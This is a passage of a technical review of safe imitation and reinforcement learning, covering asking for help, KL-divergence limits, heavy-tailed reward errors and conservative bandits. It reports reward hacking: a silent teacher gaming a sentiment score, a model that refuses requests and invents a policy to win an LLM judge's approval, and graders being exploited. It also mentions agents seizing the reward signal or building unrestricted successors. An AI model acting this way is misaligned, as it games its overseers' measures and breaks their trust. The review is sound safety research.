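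The agent would need 10²² steps to bring the regret factor down to 0.1 with ten dimensions. The bound also multiplies this factor by L and by a term that grows with the complexity of the policy class and the logarithm of T. For a class with VC dimension 1 and a million steps, the logarithm alone is about 14, so even with two dimensions the bound is uninformative unless L is small.

The 2024 paper balances queries against regret differently. With two dimensions and a million steps, its rates give about 250,000 queries and a regret factor of 0.06.

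All these figures are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer queries, as the travel agency test suggests for the other method. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect starting with a set of recordings to improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with queries.

### If the true policy is missing

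Both approaches assume realizability. If this assumption is false, the imitator can be dangerous because its candidates may all agree on a wrong action. Suppose every candidate brakes at a yellow light with certainty, but the reference policy accelerates when a lorry is close behind. The imitator then never queries at a yellow light and always brakes, even with a lorry close behind.

Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability is often unrealistic, but suggest that a good approximation may be enough. If the candidate closest to the true policy rarely causes a certain accident, the imitator will plausibly also cause it rarely, but they have not proved this.

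Plaut and colleagues also assume that the reference policy always responds the same way to the same state. A person who brakes at one yellow light and accelerates at an identical one violates this assumption. Cohen and colleagues' theorems allow such variation.

### If nobody can answer

The theorems also assume that the reference policy answers every query immediately, but a human driver may be too slow to do this. The guarantees are only as good as the reference policy. Plaut and colleagues reply that anyone who uses AI where the stakes are high should provide a supervisor who is almost always safe. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI there if no such supervisor exists.

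Supervisors may still be unavailable, especially when there are many agents. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can do nothing instead of asking. At each step, the agent either abstains and earns 0, or follows a policy it has already learned, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in one fully familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from that situation.

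The algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of ln T, which is about 14 when T is a million steps. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and tries the policy in each one until the results show that the average reward there is negative. The agent thus learns from errors that are bad but not disastrous.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per step approaches zero if each situation is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But for two dimensions and a million steps, the main term of their bound is about 83 million, ignoring constant factors, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 million in total. They also prove that no algorithm can succeed if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether the policy works.

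Their model assumes that doing nothing is safe. That may be true of a robot that hasn't yet picked up a glass, but not of a car at full speed.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a version of this idea on 12 language models that act through software tools. The models were given 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or unlocking a door, with instructions that left out something important. The researchers told the models to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, safety rose by 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. When the researchers only mentioned that quitting was possible, safety rose by 0.17 points.

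The results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o's safety score rose from 0.9 to 1.9, but its helpfulness fell from 1.2 to 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score did not improve. Most of the models started with a helpfulness score of only about 1 out of 3, so they may have quit mainly tasks they would have failed anyway. The method relies on a model's own judgement of danger and comes with no guarantee.

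### If familiarity is hard to measure

Local generalization depends on how one describes a state. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a poor description, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. They add that the agent does not need to know this description or L, as long as it can measure the distance to the nearest relevant state.

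This reply makes the distance measure the difficult part. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong. The researchers trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the agent ask for help from a second agent, which they had trained on levels like those in the test.

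They tested several signals for when to ask, each on 1,000 levels. Some used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and others used detectors of unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network. Asking for help always improved the results, but the signals based on uncertainty mostly triggered at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than those signals and about as well as the detectors.

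Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training two further models on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did much better than random. The model that received the images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The model that received only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps) than when it wasn't (13.4%).

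The researchers concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. The coin's position had never mattered in training, so the agent did not need to track it. A level with the coin in the middle would therefore look familiar if distance were measured with these features, and the agent would not ask for help where it most needed to.

### Pessimism about anything new

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) apply the idea of asking for help to an agent that maximises reward and can therefore surpass the policies it learns from. They point out that in a fully general environment, an agent guaranteed to find the best policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Their agent leaves such exploration to one or more reference policies.

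Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is a large number. After a long period of good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar situations will stay good, but a new kind of event could start permanent losses. If the agent assigns this a probability q, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A reference policy takes over when the expected value falls to −1. With L = 999, this happens by the time q reaches 0.2%.

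The agent measures novelty by the length of the shortest computer program that picks out the present moment from the record of everything so far. "The first time the car leaves the road" needs only a short program, so the agent treats that moment as very novel.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent itself never causes an event before a reference policy has caused it, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

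Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is an unspecified constant. The reference policies only need to choose a safe action, whereas the person in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had to recognise every dangerous one.

They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best reference policy, or better, on almost all steps. However, the theorem on avoiding catastrophe requires a large L, which weakens this guarantee. If a 100-bit program recognises the catastrophe, L must be at least 10³⁰, even if C is zero. The bound on the agent's shortfall grows with L², so it becomes informative only after roughly L⁶ steps, or 10¹⁸⁰ steps when L is 10³⁰.

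The agent also relies on the reference policies for a long time. It regularly gives one of them control for a while, to learn from its behaviour. Under the theorem's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policies would still be acting about 70% of the time after a million steps.

No computer can run the agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks can approximate it, but they report no experiments. The agent's caution also applies to harmless events, so it could not be the first to achieve something that is simple to describe but that the reference policies cannot do. It might also build a successor without these restrictions, which a reference policy might then be unable to stop, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not solved this problem.

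## Does a limit on divergence stop the agent doing what the demonstrator never would?

An agent might not need a reference policy to consult if a limit on its KL divergence from the behaviour policy could keep it from doing anything disastrous. Engineers can impose such a limit as a penalty on the reward, as in Safe-Support Q-Learning, or as a fixed budget for each episode. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from language models, which developers have often kept close to a base model that learned to imitate human text. In that case, the base model is the behaviour policy, and the people who wrote the text are the reference policy.

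### What a budget guarantees

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms comes in units called nats. Suppose the behaviour policy causes a certain accident in one episode in a million, and the agent may diverge from it by at most 1 nat per episode. An identity in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the worst case easy to find. It splits the total divergence into the divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities (accident or no accident) and further terms that are never negative. The agent can make the further terms zero by leaving the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. The highest accident probability q that it can reach therefore satisfies

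q ln(q/0.000001) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.999999) = 1

The solution is q ≈ 0.095, so the accident can become about 95,000 times as likely. The same calculation gives the maximum q for other limits on divergence.

| Budget per episode | Accident once in a million episodes | Accident once in a billion episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| 20 nats | 100% | 97% |

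With a divergence limit of 1 nat, making the accident a thousand times less likely under the behaviour policy lowers the agent's maximum accident probability only from 9.5% to 5.9%, because the divergence needed to make an event more likely depends on the logarithm of its original probability. The agent approaches these worst cases only if the accident earns it more reward.

If the demonstrator gives an event probability zero, any finite limit on divergence keeps the agent's probability at zero too. This guarantee covers very little for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they usually give every token (a word or part of one) a nonzero probability, although the probability of a whole text can be extremely small.

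### Close to the imitation, far from the demonstrator

The table starts from the probabilities of the behaviour policy, which is only an imitation of the reference policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can be close to the imitation and infinitely far from the reference policy. The paper's counterexample uses only two outcomes. For example, if the reference driver never runs a red light, the imitation runs one in 1,000, and the agent copies the imitation exactly, then the agent's divergence is zero from the imitation but infinite from the reference driver.

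| Divergence | Value |
|---|---|
| From the reference policy to the imitation | −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001 |
| From the agent to the imitation | 0 |
| From the agent to the reference policy | infinite |

Supervised learning makes the first of these small, and a KL limit makes the second small. Neither controls the third, the one that matters for safety. An agent that was also allowed 1 nat of KL divergence at a single light could run it 22% of the time.

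Cohen and colleagues argue that better training would not make the imitation's errors harmless, because even an ideal imitator would keep making the errors that a reward maximiser can exploit.

### Simple behaviour in new situations

Their ideal imitator is Bayesian. It updates the weights of candidate policies as in the yellow-light example, but predicts the reference policy's next action by taking the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. The candidates include every policy that a computer program can represent. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler policies start with more weight. This is called Solomonoff induction.

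In a new situation, such an imitator has to assign some probability to many different actions. Its candidates include programs that behave exactly like a careful driver until the first snowfall and then do something else. If it has never snowed, no data count against these programs, and the ones with a simple rule for snow have substantial weight. The imitator would rarely follow them by itself, but a reward maximiser can seek out whichever one yields the most reward.

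Theorem 1 of the paper makes this precise. Let ξ be the imitator and U the function that scores the agent's history, for example by adding up its rewards. Let E be an event that happens now for the first time, and let v be any score below the highest one achievable. Then some policy π has an expected score above v and

KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ's probability for the history so far) + d bits

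K is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument or, for E, recognises the event, and d is a small constant. (The printed version divides the sum by log 2, which is looser than the proof requires.) The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any candidate program and build a twin that behaves identically until E happens. After E, the twin searches for a policy that scores above v and follows it.
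2. The twin needs extra code to recognise E, to compute U and to know when its search may stop. The extra length is at most the sum above, which we can call Δ.
3. The twin's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. When E happens, the twins together hold a share of the total weight of about 2^−Δ or more, and they all predict the high-scoring policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it, which caps the divergence at Δ bits.

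Suppose Δ is 100 bits, or about 69 nats. A budget of 69 nats then lets the agent switch to near-maximal reward with certainty, and a smaller budget still lets it switch some of the time. If the agent switches with probability q and otherwise imitates, its divergence is at most 69q, so a budget of 1 nat allows a switch in at least 1.4% of cases.

The bound doesn't depend on how safe the reference policy is or how long the agent acts after the switch. The agent can also wait for a suitable event. Divergences from successive stretches of time add up, so an agent that imitates perfectly while it waits uses none of its budget.

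More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "the clock reaches step T". However long the agent has run, there is a later round number that a short program can describe. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

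The theorem is bad news only if high reward can come from bad behaviour. If a high score always meant good driving, the theorem would show that the agent can improve while diverging little from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, because the surest way to get it may be to seize control of the reward signal and prevent people from interfering. One objection is that no one trains a true Solomonoff inductor. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason for caution as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

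### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. After each reply from the student, a second model rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

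The researchers first tried the usual fixed per-token penalty for divergence. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a larger penalty kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed a network whose total divergence over an episode could not exceed a set limit, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Once an agent had gone silent, staying silent added almost no divergence. With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With a limit of 10 nats, it used nearly all of the allowed divergence switching to silence, and succeeded only some of the time.

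Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

If an agent with a budget of 10 nats always does something, the base model must do it at least once in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that real teachers repeatedly answer their students with silence that often. They conclude that the agent was probably further from the people who wrote the text than from the model that imitated them, as in the red-light example.

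They also doubled the length of the episodes without changing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Most of the divergence comes from the switch, so a longer episode gives the agent more time to benefit from it. A low average per token therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe, and they recommend tracking the total divergence.

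*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar shortcut for models that earn reward by agreeing with the majority of their own answers. A penalty that adds up over tokens stays small if the model changes only the few tokens of its final answer and leaves the long reasoning before it unchanged.

The experiment did not test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. "Search for whatever earns the most" is a short program even when the resulting behaviour is intricate. Silence is simple whatever it earns, and in this experiment it happened to earn a high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and call both the base model and the training too weak to test the theory directly. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, at least for one task with a poor reward function, because an agent found a simple behaviour that its base model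 had not ruled out, and a budget of 10 nats did not prevent it.

### A limit relative to a pessimistic imitator

Changing the measure of distance doesn't obviously help. Total variation distance, for instance, measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others. Moving five percentage points to an action that the reference driver never takes adds no more to this distance than moving them to a common one, whereas it would make the KL divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximise expected reward gain probability, even if the behaviour policy is a perfect copy of the reference policy.

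They instead keep the KL limit and replace the imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which uses the lowest probability among its kept candidates. While the true reference policy μ is among them, the pessimistic imitator ν never gives an action more probability than μ does. Every ratio π/ν is then at least as large as π/μ, and so

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

Any agent within the divergence budget relative to ν is also within it relative to the reference policy, and the probability of any action that the reference policy never takes stays at zero.

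At the yellow light from the earlier example, two candidates remained. One brakes with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.6, so the pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with 0.1. An agent that brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with 0.2 has a divergence of 0.37 nats from the pessimistic imitator. Its divergence from the true policy is 0.04 nats if the first candidate is right and 0.09 if the second is.

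The limit also prevents the agent from acting at every light. The imitator's two probabilities add up to 0.7, so an agent that always acts adds at least −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 nats of divergence at each such light and exceeds a limit of 1 nat at the third. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent choose no action, in which case it should ask a human for help.

When Cohen and colleagues proposed this remedy, nobody could compute it, because the imitator must weigh every possible program. They suggest an ensemble of networks as a possible first step, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible candidates. If the networks all missed the same plausible candidate, the one-line proof would no longer apply.

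In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't, since a person can approve of a cure for malaria without recognising the steps towards it. Another replied that normal behaviour may extrapolate to new situations about as well as reward does. A commenter also compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to the pixels mislead a classifier, and suggested checking whether a summary of the agent's text looks normal, in addition to checking the individual tokens.

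### When the reward has extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail even if the behaviour policy is perfect. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and a language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The score U is the true utility V plus an error X. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

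If the agent produces outputs with an error above t with probability 10/t, its average score rises by at least about 10, whatever t is. The KL divergence this requires, however, depends on the tail of the error distribution.

| Error threshold t | Probability of exceeding it | Cost if the base probability is 1/t³ | Cost if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
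| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail in the third column, raising the average score through rarer and more extreme errors takes less and less divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence can't noticeably improve it, and all the apparent gain is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

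If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true utility, relaxing the penalty raises the true utility without limit. Independence is a strong condition. In one example where it fails, the error averages zero at every level of utility, but large errors occur only for mediocre outputs, so selecting for ever higher scores yields only mediocre outputs.

The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They add that the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and that training may not find the policies their theorem shows to exist.

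Bounded rewards rule out catastrophic Goodhart, although clipping a reward can create new errors. If a trading agent's reward is clipped at the value for a large loss, the agent has no reason to prefer that loss to a ruinous one. Bounded rewards also don't prevent the problem described by Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues, because the theorem already assumes scores between 0 and 1.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. In their experiments, it also kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did. With a budget of 1 nat and Rényi divergence of order 2, the probability of the accident at the start of this section can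 rise from one in a million to at most about 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under KL.

However, the Rényi limit doesn't correct for differences between the imitation and the demonstrator. An agent that copies a faulty imitation has zero divergence from it by either measure. The limit also doesn't exclude the policy in Theorem 1, because the proof shows that the largest probability ratio is at most 2^Δ, so the Rényi divergence of every order is at most Δ bits.

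Another option is to limit the divergence between the states that two policies visit, since a small change in actions can lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that such a limit, measured by a quantity closely related to Rényi divergence of order 2, can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In its tests, limits on visited states gave better true reward than limits on actions in every environment. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) lists guarantees for KL penalties under heavy-tailed errors as future work.

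### KL penalties in language-model training

The published version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularised agents. By then, developers were already dropping the KL penalty from the training of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning and often train on tasks whose answers a program can check. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, removed the penalty because such a model has to move far from its starting point. It also replaced the learned reward model with a check that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

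Results with the penalty have been mixed. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), at least five projects trained successfully without it and two did well with it. A sixth project, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty pulled its model back to the starting point until its mathematics scores stopped improving. In *APO* (2025), a model without the penalty learned to reason faster but lost some of its general abilities. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this.

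A divergence penalty that keeps training stable may be far too small to keep behaviour safe. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for the penalty's coefficient, λ, and uses 1 as a stress test. Suppose a trick that fools the grader earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the penalty applies to the divergence of the whole answer. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty then multiplies the base model's odds of using the trick by e^(1/λ). For λ = 1 this factor is about 2.7. For λ = 0.04 it is about 72 billion, so a trick that the base model uses once in a million answers becomes almost certain. Training might still miss the trick, because the model has to try it before the reward can reinforce it. Algorithms that rescale rewards would change these figures.

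Some researchers leave out the penalty even when another language model does the grading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out by default because they had not seen it improve performance. In one experiment, a model learned to refuse each request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and then declare the refusal appropriate. The model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, which also uses a language model as judge. Like the teacher's silence, this is one simple pattern that earns a high score on almost any request.

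A stronger KL penalty can hold back improvement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made the model exploit its grader less often than the base model did. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty tied the model to the base model's mix of honest and exploitative answers. Some of the loss may come from poor implementation, since *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that one way of adding the penalty biases the training updates and gives worse results than unbiased versions.

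In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes how the use of the KL penalty has changed. Early developers adjusted the penalty's coefficient during training to hold the divergence near a target. Later ones mostly used a small fixed coefficient or none. The recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 to K3, all large Chinese models, have no KL penalty. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. Lambert argues that the penalty matters less with checkable rewards because they are much harder to over-optimise than learned reward models.

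Without the penalty, the training objective no longer refers to the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Safety then depends on the reward and any other safeguards the developers add. Many recent recipes still limit divergence, but they measure it from the version of the model that generated the latest training text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly keeps a KL penalty but updates the comparison model during training. Such limits keep each update small and training stable, but they don't limit how far the reward can move the model from the original demonstrations over many updates.

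## Which better strategies does staying close rule out?

A KL limit strict enough to keep an agent away from an accident also keeps it away from good strategies that the behaviour policy rarely or never uses.

### One limit on gain and harm

Suppose the return of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the agent may diverge from the behaviour policy by at most d nats over the whole episode. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, the expected returns of the two policies then differ by at most √(d/2). With d = 0.02, the bound is 0.1, so if the behaviour policy averages 0.5, the agent averages between 0.4 and 0.6.

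The same bound holds for the probability of any event, since we can count the event as a return of 1 and its absence as 0. Under a limit of 0.02 nats, the probability of a crash can rise by at most ten percentage points, and so can the probability of reaching the destination. An agent whose reward measures harm correctly will use the permitted change to improve rather than to cause harm.

The bound is nearly exact when the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, because the agent can then reach just under 60%. If the behaviour policy succeeds only 1% of the time, the agent can reach at most about 3.6%. With a budget of 0.5 nats, the inequality allows the return to change by up to 0.5, and from 2 nats upwards it no longer limits the return.

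The limit on rare accidents also applies to rare discoveries, so with a budget of 1 nat, the probability of finding a one-in-a-million solution can rise to at most 9.5%. Making an event of probability p almost certain takes about ln(1/p) nats, or 28 nats for a one-in-a-trillion event. A budget that large could also make an equally rare accident almost certain if it happened to increase the reward.

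A penalty on divergence has a similar effect. The best policy under a penalty λ must improve on the behaviour policy's return by at least λ times its divergence, or copying the behaviour policy would be better. Together with Pinsker's inequality, this limits the improvement to 1/(2λ), which is 0.1 for λ = 5.

### Three losses on one map

Suppose a car has to get from START to GOAL. The main road takes 20 minutes, the side street 12, and the river road 8, but the river road begins with an icy ramp.

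```
     ┌──── icy ramp ──── START ──── J ─────────────┐
     │                              │              │
river road                     side street     main road
     │                              │              │
     └────────── GOAL ──────────────┴──────────────┘
```

If the reference driver takes the main road on 99 drives out of 100 and the side street on one, a perfect imitator does the same, and both average 19.9 minutes. Pure imitation, including SafeDAgger, cannot improve on this average. A reinforcement learner can, by taking the faster side street more often. If each minute costs one point of reward and the penalty λ is 1, the formula for the best penalised policy gives the side street a 97% share of drives, and the average time falls to 12.3 minutes. With λ = 4, the share is only 7%.

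Now suppose the driver never takes the side street. Even though the side street is safe, the car then stays on the main road forever, however small the penalty, because the side street is outside the behaviour policy's support. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that exploring only a safe subset of states may limit performance in this way.

The river road is out of reach for a different reason. Suppose the car slides into the water if it takes the ramp at less than 40 km/h, but gets over safely at 50. Even an agent that only has to avoid accidents, with no limit on divergence, cannot work up to the right speed, because every slower attempt ends in the river.

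*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) states this limit in general terms. The safe policies may form several separate groups, and a group unconnected to the policies already known to be safe "cannot be discovered by executing only safe policies". The paper's guarantee, like SBSRL's, therefore covers only policies connected to a known safe one. Within that group, the agent becomes nearly optimal in finite time, in one run without resets. More data from the safe side of the ramp would not extend the guarantee to the river road.

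### Go without human games

The game of Go shows how far human behaviour can be from the best possible. AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion, learned from human expert moves and then from games against itself, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. DeepMind (2017), the company that built both, reports that AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion.

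The score does not measure how much strength a program loses by staying close to human play, because AlphaGo had already moved beyond its human examples through self-play. AlphaGo Zero also used a new learning method, which may account for part of the difference. Exploration is also unusually easy in Go, because a lost game harms nobody and the rules provide a perfect simulator. A car that started from random actions would have neither advantage.

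### The price of protecting a baseline

Theorists have calculated how much reward an agent gives up under a looser kind of closeness, in which it may try anything as long as it earns nearly as much as a baseline. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and its choices don't change the rewards available later.

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. At every point, their agent's total earnings must be at least 1 − α times what the default option would have earned by then. Playing the default builds up a budget that the agent can use for experiments. If the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An experiment that earns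 nothing uses up 0.45, so the agent needs nine default rounds to cover it. As the agent learns more about an alternative, it can set aside less for trying it.

With K alternatives and n rounds, the regret is of order

√(nK) + K/(α × the default's reward)

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the price of protection. For K = 4, n = 10,000 and the numbers above, these are 200 and 80. Tightening α to 0.01 raises the price to 800. Over a million rounds, the cost of learning grows to 2,000, while the price barely changes. Wu, Shariff and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this price, except perhaps for a logarithmic factor.

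*Prudent-Banker* (2026) points out that such a constraint alone could permit losses that grow in proportion to time. An agent that always earned 10% less than the default would satisfy the constraint but fall 50,000 points behind over a million rounds. Other researchers therefore limit the total loss relative to the baseline, and under that limit the baseline's support is decisive.

If the baseline always takes the same action, an agent that keeps its total loss against the baseline constant risks a loss against the best action that grows in proportion to time. Lattimore proved this in 2015, as Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) recount in *Best of Both Worlds*. The agent can learn about other actions only by trying them, and a constant limit on its loss allows too few trials. Müller and colleagues show that the agent avoids this problem if the baseline takes every action with at least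 some probability δ. Their agent then loses at most 1 point to the baseline in expectation, however the rewards vary, and about √T/δ to the best fixed strategy over T rounds.

The term √T/δ grows as δ shrinks. Over a million rounds, it is 10,000 when δ is 0.1 but a million when δ is 0.001, which is no better than losing every round. If the baseline never takes some actions, the agent can ignore them and keep its protection, but it then competes only with strategies built from the baseline's actions, which again excludes the side street.

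*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) weakens the condition for choices with several parts, such as a route made of road segments. The baseline must use every segment sometimes, but it need not ever use the best route. The agent's loss against the baseline then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. The paper also proves that without that coverage, such a tight guarantee can force a loss of order T/log T against the best choice, or roughly 72,000 over a million rounds.

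None of these bandits can get stuck, because every option remains available after a mistake. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, study an agent that moves between states. In every episode, its expected reward may be at most κ below the baseline's, so it cannot save up a budget in early episodes and spend it later. Their algorithm mixes the baseline with a more adventurous policy. The price of protection is of order

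H³SAΔ/κ²

for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where Δ is the baseline's shortfall from the best policy.

With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, Δ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the safety requirement adds 8 million points to the bound on the agent's total loss, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Following the baseline would lose 1 point per episode, so the bound falls below that loss only after about 9 million episodes. Allowing κ = 1 reduces the added amount to 80,000. The agent can also learn its baseline from recordings, if there are enough of them.

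Li, Huang and colleagues motivate the stricter constraint with the example of a robot that should learn to walk without damaging itself. But their guarantee, like SPIBB's, covers only expected reward, and preventing every catastrophe may rule out many more good strategies.

### Can language models outgrow their base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to do anything that their base models could not. The experiments mostly use problems with checkable answers and a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k shows which problems it can solve even occasionally.

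*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

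Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved.

A KL penalty cannot be the only cause of the narrowing, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in a controlled comparison of algorithms that left the penalty out. When they added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell much further, although one might expect the penalty to preserve the base model's variety.

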